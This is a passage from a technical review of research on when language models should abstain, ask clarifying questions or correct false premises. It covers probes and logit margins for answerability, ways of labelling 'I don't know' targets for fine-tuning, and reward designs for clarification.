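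The comparison doesn't show whether instruction tuning strengthens or weakens the route to the response, because base models don't follow instructions well enough for Du and Hu to build the behaviour direction in them.

Du and Hu limit their main conclusions to formal impossibility. They also tried steering on SQuAD 2.0 questions, but found only seven clear abstentions across samples of up to 50 unanswerable questions for each of the four models, so there was almost nothing to reverse by subtracting the direction. Adding it on answerable questions changed more responses than the control did, by 4 to 24 points, and the rougher test reduced wrong answers by only 0.4 points. On false-premise questions they tested only detection. A direction computed from mathematics prompts identified these questions with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.90, depending on the model.

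### The commit-abstain margin

A different approach starts from the response and works backwards. Before writing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, list 17 tokens that usually open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and treat all others as opening an answer. They define the commit-abstain margin as

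Δ = (highest logit among answer tokens) − (highest logit among abstention tokens)

Suppose the top answer token is "The", with a logit of 12.5, and the top abstention token is "Unclear", with a logit of 10.0. The margin is 2.5, so the model favours answering, and "The" is about 12 times as probable as "Unclear" (e^2.5 ≈ 12.2). If the logit of "Unclear" rose to 13.0, the margin would be −0.5 and the model would favour abstaining.

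The margin depends only on the first token, but its sign matched the model's full response in 97.6% of cases. Nguyen and colleagues measured it in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and KUQ, a set of questions that have no known definite answer. The mean AUROC was 0.811. On 27% of unanswerable questions, the margin favoured answering.

The opposite error was just as common, with the margin favouring abstention on about 29% of answerable questions. These models therefore had no general lean towards answering, at least on these datasets and prompts. Training that only made them more cautious would have led them to answer fewer unanswerable questions but abstain on more answerable ones.

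The margin also helps with diagnosis, because it measures information that has reached the output. A developer can compute it from the same model run that supplies the hidden states, then compare its AUROC with the probe's on questions without surface cues. If the probe does much better, the readout is losing information. If both do badly, the model probably lacks the representation.

#### Locating the components

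A model's final hidden state is a sum of contributions from its components, mainly attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and MLP sublayers, which process each token's state separately. The margin is therefore also a sum of contributions, apart from a small constant. In the example above, early components might have contributed +6.0 and late ones −3.5, for a total of 2.5. The late components would then have pushed towards abstention, but not enough to offset the early ones.

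Nguyen and colleagues attach a gate to each candidate component, which scales its output between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). The model's own weights stay fixed. They then set the gates in three steps:

1. Adjust all the gates together so that the margin rises on answerable questions and falls on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from that result, push every gate towards 1. If a gate stays closed anyway, its component counts as abstention-promoting.
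3. Starting again from the result of step 1, push every gate towards 0. If a gate stays open anyway, its component counts as commitment-promoting.

Components whose gates follow the pressure matter little. The rest form what Nguyen and colleagues call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contained 2.0% to 11.8% of each model's components. The circuit is sparse partly because they selected a limited number of candidates before the gating began.

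Nguyen and colleagues also followed the margin through the layers on unanswerable questions. For about the first 80% of the network's depth, contributions towards answering accumulated whether or not the model went on to abstain. The total then fell sharply below zero when the model abstained. When it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the depth and then fell too little to make it abstain. They conclude that early components push the model towards answering and that later components often fail to reverse this.

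#### What the labels mean

The component labels support this account less well than their names suggest. A label depends on whether the component adds more to the margin on answerable or unanswerable questions, not on whether it pushes towards answering or abstaining. In a worked example from the paper, a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes towards answering in both cases, but the gating labels it abstention-promoting because turning it off helps to separate the two groups. By the same logic, a component that adds 1 on answerable questions and subtracts 2 on unanswerable ones would be labelled commitment-promoting, even though it helps the model abstain when it should.

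This probably explains why removing the commitment-promoting components made the models answer more rather than less. Of all decisions, 31.7% flipped from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% flipped the other way. The margin's AUROC fell by 0.17 on average. Many of these components evidently carry information about answerability, so a developer who suppressed them to make a model more cautious would get the opposite effect.

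Strengthening the components mostly replaced one kind of error with another. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the group that promotes abstention up to threefold, the rate of wrongly answering fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the rate of wrongly abstaining rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Moving a threshold would have a similar effect. A small classifier that read the contributions separately did better than the margin, which suggests that some information about answerability is lost when the model adds them up.

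### Separate directions for knowing and saying

If the readout fails, a model's hidden states might show both that a problem is unsolvable and that the model will try to solve it anyway. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) tested seven models for this pattern on 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants that lacked essential information or contained a contradiction.

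They trained two logistic probes on the same layer. The knowledge probe learned to predict whether the problem was unsolvable. The verbalisation probe learned to predict whether the response treated the problem as unsolvable, as judged by a larger language model. AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.87 for the knowledge probe and from 0.83 to 0.94 for the verbalisation probe. The cosine between the two probes' directions ranged from 0.26 to 0.65.

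One problem asks how many licence plates have two different letters followed by two different digits, but also requires the two letters to be the same. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,170. The knowledge probe scored the problem +0.72, on the unsolvable side, while the verbalisation probe scored it −2.59, well on the solvable side. A failed readout would produce this pattern, but the example comes from the model with the weakest knowledge probe.

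Xiros and colleagues interpret the moderate cosines as evidence of two distinct representations. But the cosines alone do not establish this, because probes trained on different labels would point in somewhat different directions even if there were only one representation.

#### The effect of a hint

The prompting results are more persuasive because they don't depend on a probe. Xiros and colleagues gave the models increasingly strong hints that a problem might be unsolvable. Abstention on unsolvable problems rose in every model, but it stayed low on solvable ones. If the models couldn't tell the two kinds of problem apart, the hints should have raised both rates.

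The probes suggest that the hints affected the verbalisation signal more than the knowledge signal. When the prompt said that the problem was very likely unsolvable, the output of the verbalisation probe alone changed in 27% to 55% of cases, depending on the model, and that of the knowledge probe alone changed in 8% to 13%. Both changed together in another 7% to 20%, so the knowledge signal was still far from fixed.

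Two features of the design weaken this evidence. First, both probes read 20 tokens spread across the response, so the knowledge probe may partly detect an observation the model has already written down. In the reasoning models, however, the knowledge probe worked better than chance from the earliest part of the written reasoning. Second, the strongest hint appeared only with unsolvable problems. Unsolvable problems made up 81% of the knowledge probe's training data, against 78% of the problem set, which suggests that the data included responses to that hint. If so, the probe could gain some accuracy by detecting which prompt was used.

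#### Steering knowledge and verbalisation

Xiros and colleagues also steered along the two directions and their combination. In Qwen3-4B, steering at every token made the model abandon as many as 60% to 80% of solvable problems. Steering only at tokens where the knowledge probe's estimated probability of unsolvability was above 0.5 kept false abstentions low and still increased abstention on unsolvable problems. Results were similar in a larger Qwen3 model.

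In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, the same method changed the probes' scores but not the abstention rate. The licence-plate example comes from one of these models, where Xiros and colleagues found no evidence that either direction affects abstention.

### Does the model use the signal?

The null results for Llama and Gemma point to a general objection, which is that a probe can succeed by detecting a surface cue that plays no part in the model's response. In that case "failed readout" would be the wrong diagnosis, because the model would have no answerability signal to read.

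In an informal study of Llama-3.1-8B posted on a forum, a probe separated answerable from unanswerable SelfAware questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. The probe may have partly detected differences in wording, since a classifier that sees only the words already does well on SelfAware. The model abstained slightly more often on the answerable questions (27.4%), though some of those abstentions may have been correct if it didn't know the answer. A 3-billion-parameter model labelled the behaviour, and the author checked 15 of the labels by hand. The study covered one model and didn't try to change the signal, so its evidence is suggestive at most.

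Du and Hu's steering results answer part of the objection. They show that the impossibility direction affects responses, and the random controls make general disruption an unlikely explanation. The subtraction test is more relevant here, because it weakened the signal on prompts the models had handled correctly and often made the models answer. But it doesn't show what happens on prompts the models got wrong. The results also don't establish what the direction represents. Du and Hu controlled for length and difficulty, but they don't report a control using a classifier given only the words. A direction that partly encodes "contains a zero" could also affect responses.

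The commit-abstain margin is computed from the logits that determine the response, so it reflects information the model uses, but that information could still be surface cues. SQuAD 2.0 is the best check for this because text-only classifiers scored close to guessing on it in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The margin's AUROC there ranged from 0.640 to 0.872 across the ten models. Together with the erasure experiment on Flan-UL2, this is good evidence that models use a real answerability signal when they read a passage, though some use it poorly.

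The evidence for mathematics is less uniform. Xiros and colleagues found that both hints and steering increased abstention in the Qwen models, which supports a failed readout. In Llama and Gemma, hints increased abstention but steering did not, so those models can probably distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems in some way that the probes did not capture.

Because models differ this much, a developer should run the steering test on the model they plan to train, including unanswerable questions that the model answered. If steering makes the model abstain on those questions and leaves its responses to answerable ones mostly unchanged, training can probably build on the signal.

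## Building "I don't know" targets for supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning teaches abstention by example, so a developer has to decide which training questions get an abstention target. If the passage provided does not settle a question, or nobody can know the answer yet, annotators can label the question once and use that label for every model. The knowledge boundary, meaning which answers a model knows, differs between models, so the developer has to label it by testing the model that will be trained.

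### The R-Tuning recipe

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, set out a recipe for labels that depend on the model, and much later work builds on it:

1. Take a dataset of questions with known answers and put each question to the model.
2. Compare each response with the reference answer. Questions that the model got right go into a "certain" set and the others into an "uncertain" set.
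3. Give each question a target that shows which set it belongs to.
4. Fine-tune the model on both sets, computing the loss only on the response.

In step 3, many later studies replace the answers in the uncertain set with "I don't know". The main version of R-Tuning instead keeps the correct answer in both sets and adds a question about whether the model is sure of it, followed by "I am sure" in the certain set and "I am unsure" in the uncertain set. An application can then withhold any answer that the model marks as unsure.

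Zhang and colleagues ranked the answers by confidence and scored the ranking with average precision, which is high when correct answers rank above wrong ones. On exam subjects left out of training, R-Tuning scored 77.4 with LLaMA-13B, compared with 67.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. With a 3-billion-parameter model on the same subjects, R-Tuning scored slightly lower than ordinary fine-tuning, 24.8 against 26.1.

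The trained models also declined 91% to 97% of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware. These rates alone don't establish that labels based on a model's knowledge also teach answerability, because a model that declined every question would have scored 100%. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) applied R-Tuning to Llama 3.2-3B and tested it on both the answerable and unanswerable questions in SelfAware. The model expressed uncertainty more often on the answerable questions (87%) than on the unanswerable ones (78%).

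For a model that retrieves documents, the label should reflect what it can answer using both its own knowledge and those documents. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) therefore used a refusal as the target only when neither the model nor its retrieved documents had the answer.

### Labels from sampled answers

A single response is weak evidence of what a model knows. Models often choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same question can get a correct answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. A developer can instead sample ten answers and treat the question as known if at least five are correct.

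Suppose a model gives Christoph Schlingensief's occupation correctly half the time. The chance of exactly k correct answers in ten is

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.5^10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of ten. Adding up the chances for five to ten correct answers gives 62%. The question therefore gets its real answer as the target 62% of the time and "I don't know" the other 38%, although the model is the same in both cases. Two separate labelling runs would disagree about this question 47% of the time.

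The table shows how often other questions would get the "unknown" label:

| Chance that a sampled answer is correct | Labelled unknown, 1 sample | Labelled unknown, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 70% | 30% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 30% | 70% | 85% |
| 10% | 90% | 99.8% |

Ten samples are enough to label the clear cases reliably, but the label for a question exactly on the threshold remains unreliable however many samples are drawn. Even with 100 samples, a question the model answers correctly half the time would be labeled known only 54% of the time. Using the model's single most probable answer removes the randomness but doesn't show how close the decision was.

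Borderline questions are common. When Llama 3.2-3B answered each science question in the SciQ dataset five times, it was right two or three times on 20% of the questions.

### Why conflicting labels cause over-abstention

Questions with nearly the same hidden state can get opposite labels. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) call this static conflict in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, and argue that it leads models to decline questions they could have answered. They don't fully explain why models would err towards abstaining, but a simplified calculation suggests a reason.

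Suppose a share q of a group of similar questions has "I don't know" as the target, and the model can't tell which ones. The training loss is lowest when the model gives "I don't know" a probability of q on every question in the group. The remaining probability, 1 − q, goes to answers. If the correct answer had probability a before training, and training doesn't change how the answers compare with each other, its new probability is (1 − q)a. A model that always gives its most probable response will abstain when

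q > (1 − q)a, which means q > a / (1 + a)

For half-known questions, a is 0.5, so the model abstains once more than a third of them have abstention targets. Labelling from ten samples gives 38% of them such targets, so the trained model would decline the whole group, including the 62% labelled "known". Abstention is the most likely response even though only a minority of the examples teach it, because its targets all use the same words, while the probability of answering is divided among different answers. The effect should be weaker in practice because real models can partly tell similar questions apart.

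Labels can also go out of date during training, which Zhu and colleagues call dynamic conflict. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on questions that it already answered reliably and then tested it again. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the probability of the correct option rose for 69% of the questions where it had been below 0.5. On open-ended questions from TriviaQA, the figure was 12% to 23%. These figures count any increase, however small, so the "unknown" label may still be right for many of these questions.

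Their method, CRaFT, discards candidates for abstention targets if the model was getting better at them. From the remaining questions, it keeps the known ones on which the model is most certain and the unknown ones on which it is least certain. For open-ended questions, certainty means how similar the ten sampled answers are to each other. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, as percentages of all test questions:

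| Training | TriviaQA correct | TriviaQA wrong | MMLU correct | MMLU wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 33.2 | 66.8 | 33.1 |
| Reference answers only | 55.0 | 38.1 | 69.5 | 30.5 |
| Abstention targets by correctness | 45.4 | 13.2 | 63.9 | 21.6 |
| CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 53.3 | 9.6 |

CRaFT reduced wrong answers more than plain correctness labels did, but it didn't fix over-abstention. In seven of eight comparisons, covering two models and four datasets, training with CRaFT led to fewer correct answers than training with plain labels. The abstention targets don't account for all the lost correct answers, since fine-tuning on reference answers alone reduced the correct share on TriviaQA by almost 12 percentage points.

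### Graded labels

Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, the method proposed in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, avoids a cut in the middle of the range. The model answers each training question five times, with different example questions in the prompt each time. The share of correct answers is the question's knowledge score, which sets how much the question counts in training:

weight = (5 × score + 1) / 6

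A question the model always gets right has a weight of 1, and one it never gets right has a weight of 1/6. Every target contains the correct answer. If the score is zero, the target also ends with a special token that means "I don't know".

A question that the model gets right half the time now has only a 3% chance of getting the uncertainty token, since all five answers would have to be wrong. If at least one is right, another lucky answer raises the question's weight by only a sixth. Chance still matters for questions the model rarely gets right. If it gets a question right 20% of the time, it has a 33% chance of getting all five answers wrong.

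The main tests used Llama 3.2-3B. On HaluEval, a question set built for studying hallucination, R-Tuning put the uncertainty token on 50.2% of the model's correct answers. The new, stricter labeling rule reduced this to 22.3% with equal weights and 11.4% with graded weights, so the rule helped more than the weights did. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 29.8% for the new method and 30.3% for R-Tuning, but the new method marked only 56% of wrong answers, while R-Tuning marked 90%.

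The labels also depend on how the developer grades the sampled answers. Exact matching, which requires the same wording as the reference answer, agreed with a human annotator on 63% of HaluEval responses, while a language model acting as judge agreed on 93%. Exact matching gave 67% of the questions a score of zero, compared with 48% for the judge. After training on the exact-match labels, the model marked 25.4% of its correct answers as uncertain, more than twice the share it marked after training on the judge's labels. The same judge also graded the final test, which may have favoured the labels it produced.

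Better labels for the knowledge boundary did not teach the model to recognise every kind of unanswerable question. On SelfAware, it added the uncertainty token to 42% of answerable questions but only 16% of unanswerable ones. It may have learned to react to obscure subjects, while many of SelfAware's unanswerable questions are philosophical questions about familiar subjects. On two other datasets, it marked unanswerable questions more often than answerable ones. Wagner found that correctness and answerability are separate inside models, so a developer who wants a model to abstain both when it would answer incorrectly and when the question is unanswerable should probably include labels for both.

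### Labels without reference answers

Checking sampled answers requires a dataset with known answers, which may not exist for a developer's own field. The model's uncertainty can replace that check. In a variant of R-Tuning, Zhang, Diao and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and measured their entropy:

u = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of the samples that gave a particular answer. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, and a split of five, three and two has an entropy of 1.03. The half of the questions with the highest entropy went into the uncertain set. This variant scored higher than ordinary R-Tuning in 8 of 12 comparisons, but its training targets still contained the reference answers.

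Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, removed reference answers from training entirely. The model answers each question once, always choosing the most probable token, and its confidence is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

s = (1/m) Σ log p(token)

where m is the number of tokens in the answer. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its confidence is −0.34. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, it is −0.09. The questions with the lowest confidence get "I'm not sure" as their target, and the others get the model's own answer.

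Asaria and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions, using 700 for training and 700 for testing. No person, place or other entity appeared in both sets. Before training, confidence separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86. They then compared the method with a version that put abstention targets on the questions the model had got wrong, choosing the confidence threshold so that both versions answered about the same share of questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that were wrong:

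| Model | Before training | Trained with correctness labels | Trained with own confidence | Questions answered, own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 21.1 | 17.1 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9 | 31.6 | 28.6 | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 21.8 | 18.5 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9 | 20.8 | 17.9 | 19% |

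The differences between the two trained versions fall within the margin of error. Asaria and colleagues say only that they failed to detect a difference, and the test could easily have missed one. At 8% coverage, for example, Qwen3-1.7B answered only about 56 of the 700 questions.

Because coverage was low, both versions also lost many correct answers. Qwen3-4B answered 34% of the questions correctly before training and only about 7% afterwards. A useful assistant would need a less cautious threshold, where the two kinds of label may not perform equally well.

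A confidence signal can't flag errors that the model makes confidently, so this method trains the model to repeat them. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all questions got wrong answers that were too confident for the signal to flag. This figure must come from a much looser threshold than those in the table, where only 2% to 7% of all questions got wrong answers.

The method also works only for the knowledge boundary. In Wagner's tests, answer confidence poorly predicted whether a question had an answer. A probe on the hidden states could also supply labels or help clean existing ones.

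### The wording of the target

A fixed phrase such as "I don't know" is easy to count and contains no claim that could be false. An explained refusal, such as "The passage mentions the treaty but does not name it", is more useful because the user can check it and see what is missing. Explanations work well when the label depends on the question or its context, since an annotator can identify the reason. At the knowledge boundary, the label comes from a count of wrong answers, which doesn't show why the model failed, so a detailed explanation would often be invented. A short, plain statement is probably safer there, because training on invented explanations could teach the model to invent others.

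Varying the wording of "I don't know" targets may keep a model from tying abstention to one phrase, but each version has to suit the question. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 80 generic refusals in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. One begins "I cannot independently verify the premises underlying your question", which would be misleading if the premises were sound and the model lacked the answer.

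#### Uncertainty tokens

A special token gives software a clear signal, and a developer can suppress it when an application always needs an answer. In the HaluEval tests of knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, the model marked 11.4% of its correct answers with the token when it came after the answer and 26.8% when it came before, though accuracy was almost the same. A likely reason for the difference is that a model can judge an answer better once it has written it.

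Accuracy on HaluEval was 29.8% when the token came after the answer and 21.2% when it replaced the whole answer. The comparison is uneven because the 29.8% includes correct answers followed by the token, which an application that withholds marked answers would not show. Without them, accuracy was 26.4%, so placing the token at the end still preserved more correct answers.

The same correction changes the comparison with SEAL, an earlier method. Whenever the model's top prediction for a token differs from the reference, SEAL moves part of the training target's probability to an uncertainty token. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* concludes that SEAL is less accurate than knowledge-weighted fine-tuning. When only unmarked answers are counted, SEAL gave slightly more correct answers than knowledge-weighted fine-tuning on all five datasets, but it marked fewer of its wrong answers as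 uncertain.

When the token comes at the end, the model still writes the wrong answer first, so the application has to wait for the token instead of displaying the response as the model writes it.

### The share of abstention examples

The share of examples with abstention targets affects how readily a model abstains, even when each label is reasonable. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models said "I don't know" about 60% of the time when abstention targets were put on the questions the model had got wrong, as in R-Tuning, and about 30% of the time when they were put on a random 30% of questions.

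Jha and colleagues blame the higher rate of abstention examples for weak results later and suggest keeping it to 20% to 30%, but they didn't test this, and their results don't clearly support it. After reinforcement learning with the same settings, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on R-Tuning labels got 21% of answers right on mathematics, while one trained on random labels got 35%. On medical questions, the figures were 47% and 39%. With about 100 test questions, each figure could be off by about 10 points.

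Random labels can set how often a model abstains, but they contain no information about when it should. On the medical questions, the model trained on random labels was right on 49% of the questions it answered, compared with 48% for the untrained model when "I don't know" was among its options.

Other studies used very different shares of abstention examples. CRaFT trained on four for every answered example. In knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, 48% of HaluEval questions scored zero and so got the uncertainty token, but they were weighted low, so they made up about 19% of the total weight. This may partly explain why the graded weights reduced over-abstention.

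No single share of "I don't know" targets will suit every dataset, so it makes sense to train with several and compare the resulting models on a validation set that contains both known and unknown questions. Counting only abstentions on unknown questions would favour the largest share.

### Preference pairs

An abstention target makes "I don't know" more probable but doesn't show the model when that response is a mistake. Preference pairs can do both. For an unknown question, the preferred response is "I don't know" and the rejected one is a wrong answer. For a known question, the preferred response is the correct answer and the rejected one is "I don't know", which discourages over-abstention. A developer who has already sampled ten answers per question can take most of the responses for these pairs from those samples.

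The labels can still conflict, because two questions that the model gets right only some of the time could produce opposite preferences. A simple precaution is to build pairs only from questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. This fits the earlier use of DPO as a second stage after supervised fine-tuning to make over-cautious models answer more.

### Editing an existing dataset

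Abstention targets are usually a small part of the training data, and some of the other examples may teach the model to answer when it shouldn't. Luo and colleagues looked for such examples among 64,000 from a general fine-tuning dataset and tested ways to handle them, using four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

They first measured how probable each model made abstention responses to 300 unanswerable questions. An influence function then estimated how that measure, f, would change if one training example z counted slightly more:

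influence(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the example's loss, ∇f is the gradient of the abstention measure, and H describes how the total training loss curves around the trained weights. A positive value means that giving the example more weight should make abstention more likely.

In one high-scoring example, the prompt asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declines. In a low-scoring example, the prompt asks whether two obscure pieces of music are similar, and the response compares them anyway.

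For each model, Luo and colleagues took the 1,600 examples with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest. They retrained the model after deleting one of these groups, doubling its weight, or replacing its responses with abstentions. They also made the same changes to random groups of the same size.

Deleting and reweighting had small, inconsistent effects and sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Rewriting worked much better. The table shows the results of rewriting the lowest-scoring group. Recall is the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and precision is the percentage of its abstentions that were appropriate:

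| Model | Recall, original data | Recall, random group rewritten | Recall, lowest-scoring group rewritten | Precision, original data | Precision, lowest-scoring group rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 49.0 | 66.3 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 63.2 | 74.6 | 63.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 49.3 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 63.3 | 77.0 | 67.7 |

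Changing 2.5% of the examples raised recall by 7 to 16 points. But precision fell in every model, and the overall accuracy of the abstention decisions changed by less than 1.5 points. The models abstained more often without becoming much better at deciding when to do so.

The gains were largest for questions with unknown answers or false premises, which were the main kinds among the 300 questions used for scoring. For underspecified questions, rewriting the selected examples was not consistently better than rewriting random ones. Developers who care about a particular kind of question should therefore include it in the scoring set.

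These results are a reason to correct misleading responses rather than delete them, since a corrected response also gives the model a good example to learn from. Luo and colleagues gave every selected example an abstention response, whether or not its question had an answer, which may explain some of the lost precision. A more careful approach would use the scores to find candidates, then rewrite only the responses to questions the model should decline.

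The scoring takes a lot of compute for large models, but it may not have to be repeated for each one. Luo and colleagues trained the three larger models on groups chosen with the 1-billion-parameter model, and these groups usually still worked better than random ones.

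## Targets for underspecified and false-premise questions

A bare "I don't know" is usually the wrong target for an underspecified or false-premise question, which calls for a clarifying question or a correction instead. Changing a single word can change which target a question needs:

| Question | Target |
|---|---|
| "In what year did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?" | "1911." |
| "In what year did Marie Curie win her Nobel Prize?" | "She won two: physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911." |
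| "In what year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" | "She won two, in 1903 and 1911. There was no third." |

The second question is underspecified, but both possible answers fit in one sentence, so asking which prize the user means would waste time. A clarification target makes more sense when there are many possible answers, as with the dog's dose, or when each answer would take a lot of work. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with a missing premise, and allows conditional answers as well as asking and abstaining. The answer to the problem about John's 24 dollars is a conditional answer that covers both rates of spending.

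A target for a false-premise question should correct the mistake and then give whatever help is still possible. If a user asks why Albert Einstein won the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics, the model can say that he won the 1921 prize and still explain why. *CREPE* (2022) similarly argues that a model can answer such questions by stating the false assumption and correcting it, although earlier work classed them as unanswerable. Wagner later tested probes on the Reddit questions that *CREPE* introduced.

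### Making underspecified questions from complete ones

Transcripts of people asking each other good clarifying questions are scarce, so researchers usually work backwards from complete requests:

1. Take a complete request.
2. Remove one or more details and rewrite the rest as a natural request.
3. Give the complete version to a second language model, which plays the user.
4. Show the model in training only the shortened version, and let it ask questions before it responds.
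5. Score its questions or its final response against the complete version.

For image generation, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, split long image descriptions into separate details, each with a yes-or-no check such as "Is the car red?", and hid between 1 and 15 of the details. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, used professional writing tasks from 25 fields and hid the recommended procedure and the required output. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information such as error messages from software bug reports.

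A removed detail may not matter, in which case the model should answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues checked this by giving 700 shortened bug reports to a coding agent, a model that edits and runs code. The agent fixed 23.7% of the bugs, compared with 43.8% with the full reports, so the missing details mattered overall.

The simulated user can also cause problems. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, instructed their simulated user never to reveal the answer, to give only the one detail requested, and to push back on vague questions. GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model worked about equally well in this role, but a 3-billion-parameter model gave much worse results. In a manual check of eight conversations, its replies matched the intended meaning only once. For example, when asked which period the user meant, it replied "Fiscal Year 2019", although the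 intended period was the first to the second quarter.

A model trained only on requests that lack something never learns when to answer directly. This applies to the data of Huang, M R and Vijayvargiya and their colleagues. A developer who wants a general assistant should therefore keep many of the complete requests and pair them with direct answers.

### When to ask

M R and colleagues define the value of a question as the assistant's best expected result after the user replies, minus its best expected result without asking. Suppose a user asks for a company's revenue without giving a year, and the model assigns a 60% probability to 2019 and 40% to 2018. Answering for 2019 would be right 60% of the time, while asking first would nearly always lead to the right answer, so the question is worth about 40 percentage points, minus the trouble it causes the user. If 2019 were 95% likely, the question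 would be worth only 5 points, and it would probably be better to answer and mention the assumed year.

Training data usually contain only a label, "ambiguous" or "clear". Li and colleagues turn this label into a bonus in their reinforcement learning method, CIGAsk:

| | Model asks | Model answers without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

These bonuses favour asking. If the model estimates that a question is ambiguous with probability p, the expected bonus is 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) = 0.6p − 0.3 for asking and −0.3p for answering, so asking has the higher expected bonus whenever p is above 1/3. The threshold would be 1/2 if answering a clear question directly also earned +0.3. Li and colleagues train with GRPO, which reduces this difference because it rescales the rewards within each group of attempts.

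Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, use no ambiguity label. Their model earns a base reward S for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. If it asked n questions on the way to a correct answer, it also earns

S × (5 − n)/4 × helpfulness

where a language model scores the helpfulness of the questions from 0 to 1. A correct answer after one fully helpful question earns 2S, while a correct answer without questions earns S. Chen and colleagues say that this rewards direct answers to clear questions, but by their formula the model earns more by asking first, unless the judge gives the question a score of zero.

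### What to ask

A clarifying question can come at the right time and still be too vague to help. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a financial table that covers both 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019, so the answer is 73,260. Before training with CIGAsk, the model asked for "more context", the user only repeated the question, and the model answered 131,028. After training, the model asked which period the user meant and gave the right answer.

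To reward the better question, Li and colleagues measure how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer:

information gain = log P(right answer, with the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

The model's question stays in the conversation in both cases. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.30 without the reply and 0.75 with it. The gain is −0.288 − (−1.204) = 0.916. Li and colleagues limit gains to between −0.5 and 2.0 and multiply them by 0.3 to get the reward. Here are some possible replies, with invented probabilities:

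| User's reply | P(right answer) with the reply | Gain | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "As of December 31, 2019" | 0.75 | 0.92 | +0.27 |
| "I'm asking about the operating loss carryforward" | 0.31 | 0.03 | +0.01 |
| "2018", by mistake | 0.12 | −0.92, limited to −0.50 | −0.15 |

The last row shows why the simulated user has to be reliable. The model asked a good question, but training would discourage asking it because the simulated user's reply was wrong.

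Both probabilities come from a fixed copy of the model. In a comparison run, Li and colleagues computed them with the model being trained, so the scoring changed during training. The final answers from that run had an F1 score (word overlap with the reference answers) of 0.607, compared with 0.795 when the probabilities came from the fixed copy.

Training then compares each gain with the others from attempts at the same prompt. If only one question appears in the whole group, there is nothing to compare it with and its gain has no effect. Information gain therefore can't do much to make a model start asking. Results on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables, fit this. Each row shows a version of Qwen2.5-7B:

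| Training | F1 of final answers | Asked on ambiguous questions | Asked on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, answer reward only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer reward and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer reward and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The bonus made the model ask much more often. Adding information gain to the bonus raised the F1 of the answers the model gave after asking from 0.700 to 0.768. The exact differences are uncertain because each row comes from a single training run. Li and colleagues also chose the size of the bonus by comparing three values on the same questions they report results for, which probably inflates the scores in the last row.

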